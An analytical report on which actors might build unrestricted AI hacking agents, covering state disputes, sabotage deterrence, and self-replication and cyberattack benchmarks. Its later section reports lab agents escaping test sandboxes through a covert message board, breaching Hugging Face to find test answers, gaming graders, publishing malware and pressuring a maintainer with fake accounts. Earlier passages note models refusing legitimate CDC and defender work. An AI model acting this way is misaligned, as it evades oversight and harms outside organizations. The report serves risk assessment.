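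The department argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. Thayer (2026) agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that such a veto leaves commanders uncertain about what their equipment will do. The appeals court majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

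The two restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model it had delivered. Partly for this reason, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found no real basis for fearing sabotage and held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The appeals court was applying a different law, and its majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). That fear makes more sense for future models than for those already delivered. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic helped fix the problem.

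For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors. As of 20 November, the appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that day that it would.

The department wanted to decide for itself whether Claude could control fully autonomous weapons, but none of this shows that it had such a weapon ready. Anthropic's refusal did not leave it short of models. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department at about the time of the break. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, so other labs now have a better idea of what a similar refusal might cost them.

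### Agencies and contractors

Officials and agencies within a state can act at odds with one another, which assessors often overlook when they write about what "China" or "the Pentagon" wants. In the dispute with Anthropic, for example, a single official sent conflicting signals. On 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo that called the company an unacceptable security threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about a contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model despite the president's order.

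Other governments are no more unified. Two Russian intelligence services broke into the Democratic National Committee's network, one in 2015 and the other in 2016, apparently without coordinating. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for government clients. The prosecutors alleged that i-Soon had dealt with at least 43 offices of China's intelligence and police ministries, and that it sometimes broke into networks on its own initiative, then tried to sell the data. A contractor like this could build an unrestricted agent that no senior official had asked for, then offer it to several agencies.

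It is useful to profile the agency or contractor that would run the agent, because that organization's budget may be a tiny fraction of the state's, and its managers may care more about beating another agency than about the country's foreign policy. One agency's caution is also weak evidence that others are cautious. A foreign ministry can sincerely promise restraint while a military unit it has never heard of tests an agent.

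### Attribution, sanctions and agreements

A state that wants to punish another for using an agent must first work out who was responsible. AI makes this harder, since a skilled-looking attack no longer suggests that a state was behind it. Closed models make it easier in one respect, because their developers can study the attacker's instructions, which is how Anthropic could describe GTG-1002's approvals in detail.

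Sanctions have a poor record against espionage. The United States sanctioned Russia in April 2021 over the SolarWinds hack, which it attributed to the SVR. Within three years, SVR hackers had broken into the email accounts of senior Microsoft staff, and they may also be behind GTG-20006. Sanctions could have discouraged other operations, which nobody can count because they never happened. But governments generally expect to spy on each other, and most would accept sanctions on a few officials in exchange for a rival's drone designs. An attack that killed people would be different because it could bring military retaliation.

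Agreements so far cover narrow points. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. In November 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That December, 166 states voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons that called for more talks rather than a ban. The main difficulty with a broader agreement is verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state can copy an agent in minutes and restore the agent's restrictions before an inspection.

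### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep a promise to stop without a threat behind it. They consider a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The rival could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and may then dominate everyone else. Either outcome threatens the state, so it will try to disable the project. Because every government can expect this, none should risk a bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

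The sabotage could escalate in stages:

1. Spying on the developer's staff and communications.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same sites.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attack is much easier than defence. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders or hackers could still get in. They think this kind of deterrence already exists but needs maintenance. Each side must know how the other would respond, and must be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They recommend inspections to help tell the two apart, and remote sites for data centres so that an attack wouldn't endanger a city. They also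 want chips kept away from terrorists and small rogue states, which might not respond to threats rationally.

Critics mostly doubt that states could judge AI progress accurately or react in time. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that chips and buildings are unreliable signs of progress towards superintelligence, so states could miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued the same year that states would need clearer and earlier triggers for intervening, because it might be too late once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

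Imperfect detection considerably weakens the threat of sabotage. If rivals would notice a secret project 90% of the time, and their sabotage would then succeed 60% of the time, the project would survive in 46% of cases. A government that expected success to bring lasting dominance, or expected a rival to try anyway, might accept those odds. A state whose project fails can also often repair the damage and start again, unlike a nuclear attacker, which faced near-certain destruction.

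MAIM also applies to only a small part of what states might build, because it is a threat against huge training projects that depend on visible data centres. A military unit running an agent on 38 chips wouldn't need such a data centre, and destroying its chips wouldn't destroy other copies of the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states get better at cyberattacks on AI projects, so that they needn't resort to missiles. Capable hacking agents would be an obvious way to do that, which gives states another reason to build them.

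The profile groups states by means, using Zhang's tiers for the agency or contractor that would run the agent. The other entries are judgements and are least certain for governments that publish little.

| Part | State with leading AI companies | State that adapts open models | State that rents or steals access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Tier 4–5, mostly through companies | Tier 3–4 | Tier 1–3 |
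| Money | Tier 5 | Tier 4–5 | Tier 3–5 |
| Organization | Tier 5, divided among rival agencies | Tier 3–5 | Tier 2–5, often through contractors |
| Motive | Military advantage, intelligence, fear of a rival | Same, plus independence from foreign suppliers | Mostly intelligence |
| Attitude to harm | Wants to harm chosen opponents; accepts some harm to others | Same | Same |
| Attitude to losing control of an agent | Doesn't want it, but may accept a risk to keep up | Same, with less ability to test for it | Often hasn't considered it |
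| Deterrability by punishment | Low for spying, high for attacks that could start a war | Low to moderate for spying, high for attacks that could start a war | Moderate if it depends on trade or foreign aid |
| Deterrability by denial | Low; can usually find another supplier | Low once it has the weights | Moderate; developers can ban accounts, but open models are an alternative |

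## Which builders matter at dangerous capability levels

It matters far more who builds unrestricted agents once the agents reach a dangerous capability level. This is a stated level of ability at which an agent could cause catastrophic harm or at which ordinary means could not shut it down. Three levels need separate treatment because different builders will reach them at different times:

- At the cyberattack level, an agent can take over a defended organization's network by itself, given only a goal.
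- At the replication level, it can get its own computing power, copy itself to new machines and survive attempts to remove it, all without human help.
- At the research level, it makes AI research go at least twice as fast as people could manage alone. (The factor of two is just a convenient cut-off.)

An agent can reach one of these levels without reaching the others. For example, an agent that is excellent at hacking may still stop running as soon as someone cancels the account that pays for it.

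### Autonomous cyberattacks

According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. Two years later, the best models completed half, and one had completed tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It lowered this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon exceeded even the faster trend.

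Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on networks. It finished the harder one in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on separate expert-level tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview (The Decoder). Later that year, GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5.

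Leading closed models therefore reached the cyberattack level during 2026, at least in tests, and open models are close behind. The dates were hard to predict. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. Anyone extending that trend would have expected the model's abilities in about November 2026, but they arrived in April.

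Most of the jump was in turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI found it less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

### Replication

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, with setting out the danger of "rogue replication" in 2024, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. In 2025, AISI's researchers published RepliBench, which tests the necessary skills separately: obtaining resources and a model's weights, running the weights on new machines, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

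A task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so those scores overstate how reliably it solves tasks. A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

AISI has since tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 scored under 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had scored over 60%. They were good at early steps such as buying computing power and worse at later ones such as keeping their access to it. The tasks are simplified, and success at each one doesn't guarantee success at the whole sequence. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

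Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined several of these stages. An agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to get into the machine running the application, copy a model's weights and scaffold onto that machine, and start the copy. A run succeeded only if the copy answered requests. Agents running on closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open model's instead.

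| Model | What it copied | Success, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | An open model | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | An open model | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | An open model | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | An open model | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | An open model | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | Itself | 33% |

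The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs. It succeeded in 19% of the remaining runs, or 7% of all runs. But a builder can remove refusals from an open model, so the 19% figure better indicates what a determined person could achieve.

In another test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy attacked a machine in Finland, and the next copy attacked one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the prompt. The model runs on one chip that costs $1–2 an hour to rent.

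The targets were easy, though. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. The machine also needed a suitable AI chip, which few servers on the internet have. A self-copying agent spreads only if each copy produces more than one other copy, on average, before someone removes it:

$$n \times v \times s > 1$$

Here $n$ is the number of machines a copy can attack before removal, $v$ is the share of them that are suitable and vulnerable, and $s$ is the success rate on those. Suppose a copy attacks one machine an hour and survives for 14 days, the median time intruders went undetected in 2025, for a total of 336 attempts. In the runs where copies launched the next attack themselves, about 6% succeeded. At that rate, the agent would keep spreading only if more than 5% of the machines it attacked were suitable and vulnerable. If 0.1% were, each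 copy would produce an average of 0.02 others and the outbreak would die out.

Current open models can copy themselves to weakly defended machines, but nobody has shown that they could keep spreading across the real internet. They would also have to pay for any computing they didn't steal, which the agents in the Spore.fun experiment mostly failed to do for long. In its tests up to 2025, AISI had seen no model try to copy itself without being asked, but that matters less when a builder can ask it to.

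Developers have meanwhile given replication less weight in their release decisions. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate autonomously. Anthropic downgraded this trigger to a checkpoint in a 2024 version and dropped it from the thresholds for stronger safeguards in the 2026 version. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a lab's decision to release a model is evidence about this level.

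### Faster AI research

There is less public evidence on the research level because the most relevant work happens inside the labs. AISI found that in late 2023 the best models completed under 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and that by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that the length of the tasks agents can finish doubles about every four months. On that trend, an agent that managed one-hour tasks in mid-2025 would manage 16-hour tasks, about two working days, by late 2026.

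Research also takes chips, which favours large builders. Repeating the training of the much smaller Kimi K2.5 would take more than 12 years on the 38 or so chips needed to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with three months on 1,900 chips. If the agent discovered a way to train ten times more efficiently, the training would still take it 15 months, while a lab with the same discovery and 1,900 chips would need nine days.

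The table combines these results with the open-weight lag. Its dates are estimates, and the last row has no date because no public test could support one.

| Level | Leading labs, and states that can use their models | Companies, criminal groups and states that rely on open models | Individuals, including most people who want mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | From about April 2026 | From November 2026 for moderately defended networks; between February and May 2027 for an open match to GPT-6 Astra | Same dates through a hosting company; probably about a year later than the labs on home hardware |
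| Replication | Weak targets from early 2026; not shown against defended ones | Weak targets from about spring 2026 | Same, with one rented chip |
| Research | First; they may be partly there already | Some months after the labs, with much less benefit | May get the agent, but not the chips to use it well |

### From one builder to many

The chance that at least one of $N$ independent builders releases a dangerous agent is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is each builder's chance of doing so. When $p$ is small, this chance depends almost entirely on $N \times p$, the expected number of builders who release one. It is about 10% when the expected number is 0.1 and about 95% when it is 3.

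Restricting access works best while few people can build the agent. Halving the expected number of builders from 0.1 cuts the risk from about 10% to 5%, but halving it from 6 only cuts the risk from 99.8% to 95%. Once many people can build the agent, restrictions can still make harm less frequent, but they can't do much to prevent the first case.

The formula treats $p$ as fixed, but many builders will first try to judge whether releasing an agent would do more good than harm. In 2016 Bostrom and two other philosophers, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, described a problem with such decisions, which they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each estimates its value independently and imperfectly. If each person acts whenever their own estimate is positive, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.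 The group then acts too often, even if every member means well and their estimates are right on average.

Suppose that releasing an agent has a true value of −1, and that each builder's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Each builder then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be good. With five builders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

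Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone, for example by deferring to the group's overall judgement. If the five builders agreed to release the agent only when at least three favoured it, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 58% to 3%.

The unilateralist's curse affects developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights, as well as startups and accelerationists who expect their agents to do good. It is weaker when everyone relies on the same evidence, because they then tend to be right or wrong together. It doesn't apply to people who want mass harm, since they would release an agent because they had correctly judged it to be dangerous.

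### A worked estimate

An assessor can compare groups by estimating how many people or organizations each contains, then multiplying by the share willing to run an unrestricted agent, the share able to, and the share that nothing deters. Each share applies only to those left after the previous step. Using shares of the whole group instead would, for example, make the estimate too high if willing people are less skilled than average.

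The figures below are for agents at the cyberattack level over one year. All the inputs are illustrative. The estimate of 8,000 people who want mass harm comes from Bostrom's guess of one in a million, and the other inputs are even rougher.

| Group | Number | Willing | Able | Undeterred | Expected builders | After two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups and lone hackers | 50,000 | 10% | 5% | 80% | 200 | 40 |
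| Hobbyists and independent developers | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 50 | 250 |
| State agencies and contractors | 200 | 25% | 40% | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Startups and other companies | 2,000 | 2% | 50% | 30% | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerationists and successionists | 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| People who want mass harm | 8,000 | 5% | 1% | 100% | 4 | 4 |

The last column changes two inputs. The share of willing criminals falls from 10% to 2%, assuming most want a person to check an agent's work before a mistake costs them a ransom. The share of willing hobbyists rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which might happen if a popular scaffold shipped with approvals turned off and a model that doesn't refuse requests. With these changes, criminals drop from 70% of all builders to 12%, and hobbyists become the largest group. Both changes are easily defensible, so the ranking in such a table is only as reliable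 as the evidence for its most uncertain column.

The groups at the bottom are less sensitive to these two changes. The expected number of people who want mass harm and act is only four, but the chance that at least one acts is still 98%, so at the cyberattack level a defender should plan for someone from every group. At the research level, the share able to act is close to zero for everyone except large companies and states, so the expected numbers in most rows fall to nearly zero.

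### Computing power and timing

Counting builders gives a teenager with one chip the same weight as an intelligence service with thousands. Suppose a hobbyist uses 1 chip, a person who wants mass harm uses 2, a criminal group 10, an accelerationist 20, a company 500 and a state agency 5,000. Under the original estimates, states would then have 95% of the chips despite being 7% of the builders, while criminals, who make up 70% of the builders, would have 2%.

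Builders with more chips don't always do more harm. A state may use most of its chips for quiet spying, while someone who wants mass harm would aim every run at causing damage. Replication would also make chip count a poor guide to harm, because a single chip would be enough to start an outbreak if each copy of an agent produced more than one other.

Early access to a new ability also increases the harm a builder can do. Suppose a new ability exposes 100 networks and defenders fix half of the remaining ones every two months. A builder who has the ability on the first day can attack all 100, but one who waits five months for an open model will find only about 18 still exposed. The first builder can therefore do more than five times as much damage with the same agent. The labs that develop each new ability have the earliest access to it.

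### When the labs' own agents broke out

In 2026 several of those labs disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems during safety tests. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they turned a shared software server into a message board, found a way through it to the internet, and told other agents how to follow.

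The agents then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they expected the grader to also check their method. The grader did not check it, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores. OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for similar shortcuts.

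The company also missed chances to stop them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board. A security alert in June led staff to the board again, but they decided the test could continue.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude entered the real systems of three organizations. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The three models involved behaved differently:

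- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that a system was real and continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to thinking it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
- A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

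Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description fits the third case better than the first. At first, the company could reach only two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

AISI also had an incident in its July test, when an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get a malicious change into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without its hacking safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

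Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had behaved similarly. Google had three cases, and its model stopped each time after finding that the target was a real company. Willison (2026) notes that Google knew about the cases in July but kept quiet until the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

During these tests, nobody approved the agents' steps, and the developers had deliberately reduced the limits on what the agents would do. The agents were therefore close to unrestricted in this report's sense, although outsiders usually treat their developers as the cautious party. A lab that withholds a model from customers may still run it more than 100,000 times in tests. At a chance of one in 23,500 per run, the formula for many builders would predict several break-ins.

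The estimate should therefore include the four labs as a seventh group. They are few compared with 200 criminal groups, but all four can build such agents, they have the most chips, and they get each new capability first.

This doesn't make cautious labs as dangerous as everyone else. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and told Hugging Face what had happened. Nobody could lock away the weights of an open model already on thousands of machines. The harm was also limited. A fair comparison is hard, because a hobbyist or a spy agency whose agent broke into the wrong network would probably never publish a report about it. But the incidents do undermine the assumption that a lab's unreleased agents are safe.

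### The few, the many, or neither

People who think the few best-resourced builders matter most can point to those builders' chips and early access. The argument is strongest at the research level, where the first lab or state to reach it could use its agents to increase its lead. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, add that the most capable agents depend on a small number of cloud providers.

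The same facts make large builders easier to watch. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to those cloud providers the most reliable place to look for an agent that has escaped control. An agent that runs entirely on private hardware leaves far fewer traces for outsiders to find.

The case for worrying about many small builders is that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are openly released. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) gives the example of Meta's open model Llama 2, whose safety training cost about $200 in server fees to remove. The essay argues that someone will always do this to a powerful open model, if only for fun.

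Small risks also build up because a published model can't be withdrawn, whereas a developer could withdraw a closed model after the first warning. If use of a published model had a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance over 20 years would be about 33%. But the yearly chance should fall as defenders fix the weaknesses that the model can exploit, so 33% is probably too high for a model that is dangerous only because it can hack. This reasoning would not apply to an agent that kept copying and improving itself.

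The third position is that neither group matters as much as it seems, because defenders will have stronger AI than attackers. Soon after Bengio's essay appeared, a critic objected that by the time anyone can build a superhuman rogue AI, other people will have superhuman AI too, so the rogue system would have to defeat those systems as well as unaided humans. Bengio's risk formula includes a term for existing defences that can cover this objection, but his three-step argument leaves such defences out.

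The critic also suggested three ways Bengio could still be right. Nobody may know how to make an AI that is both strong enough to defend people and safe enough to trust. Careful developers may agree not to build such systems while someone else ignores the agreement. Or destruction may be easier than prevention, so that destroying the world takes an AI of strength 200, say, while protecting it takes one of strength 300.

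The lag between closed and open-weight models allows a rough test of the last possibility. Defenders using closed models are about five months ahead of attackers using open ones. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the defenders' models are about 2.1 times as strong. That is enough if defence needs an AI 1.5 times as strong as the attacker's, as in the critic's example. If defence needs an AI three times as strong, the lead would have to be more than seven months. This calculation uses the length of hacking tasks as a proxy for strength and assumes that defenders actually use the better model.

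Some organizations that already have excellent experts clearly still gain from more capable AI. Epoch AI looked at 21 such organizations that used Mythos Preview to check their software. The number of serious flaws they reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Part of the rise must come from extra spending, since Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The rise is still evidence against the AI Frontiers essay's claim that rich countries would gain little from equally capable AI because they already have excellent experts.

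Hugging Face's response to the OpenAI agents supports both sides. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI system that sorts security alerts helped staff detect the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. But the closed models they tried first refused, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines.

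Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that defenders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. His argument for open models is reasonable, but the case shows a weakness in the third position. The attackers' agents ran on a model more capable than GLM-5.2 and had no such restrictions, so for a few days the defenders had the weaker AI. The agents had also taken credentials before anyone stopped them. Labs could fix part of this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance. The company itself says that its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

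Each position is most convincing at a different level. At the cyberattack level, stronger AI will probably protect organizations that can afford it and install fixes quickly. Hospitals, small firms and volunteer projects often can't, and their main danger is the large number of criminals and careless hobbyists. States are the bigger threat to well-defended targets.

At the replication level, the number of small builders would matter most if agents learned to find enough vulnerable machines, because any one builder could start an outbreak. For now, the shortage of suitable machines protects people better than the builders' good intentions do. At the research level, a few builders matter far more than the rest. They include the cautious labs, whose test environments need as much scrutiny as the products they release.
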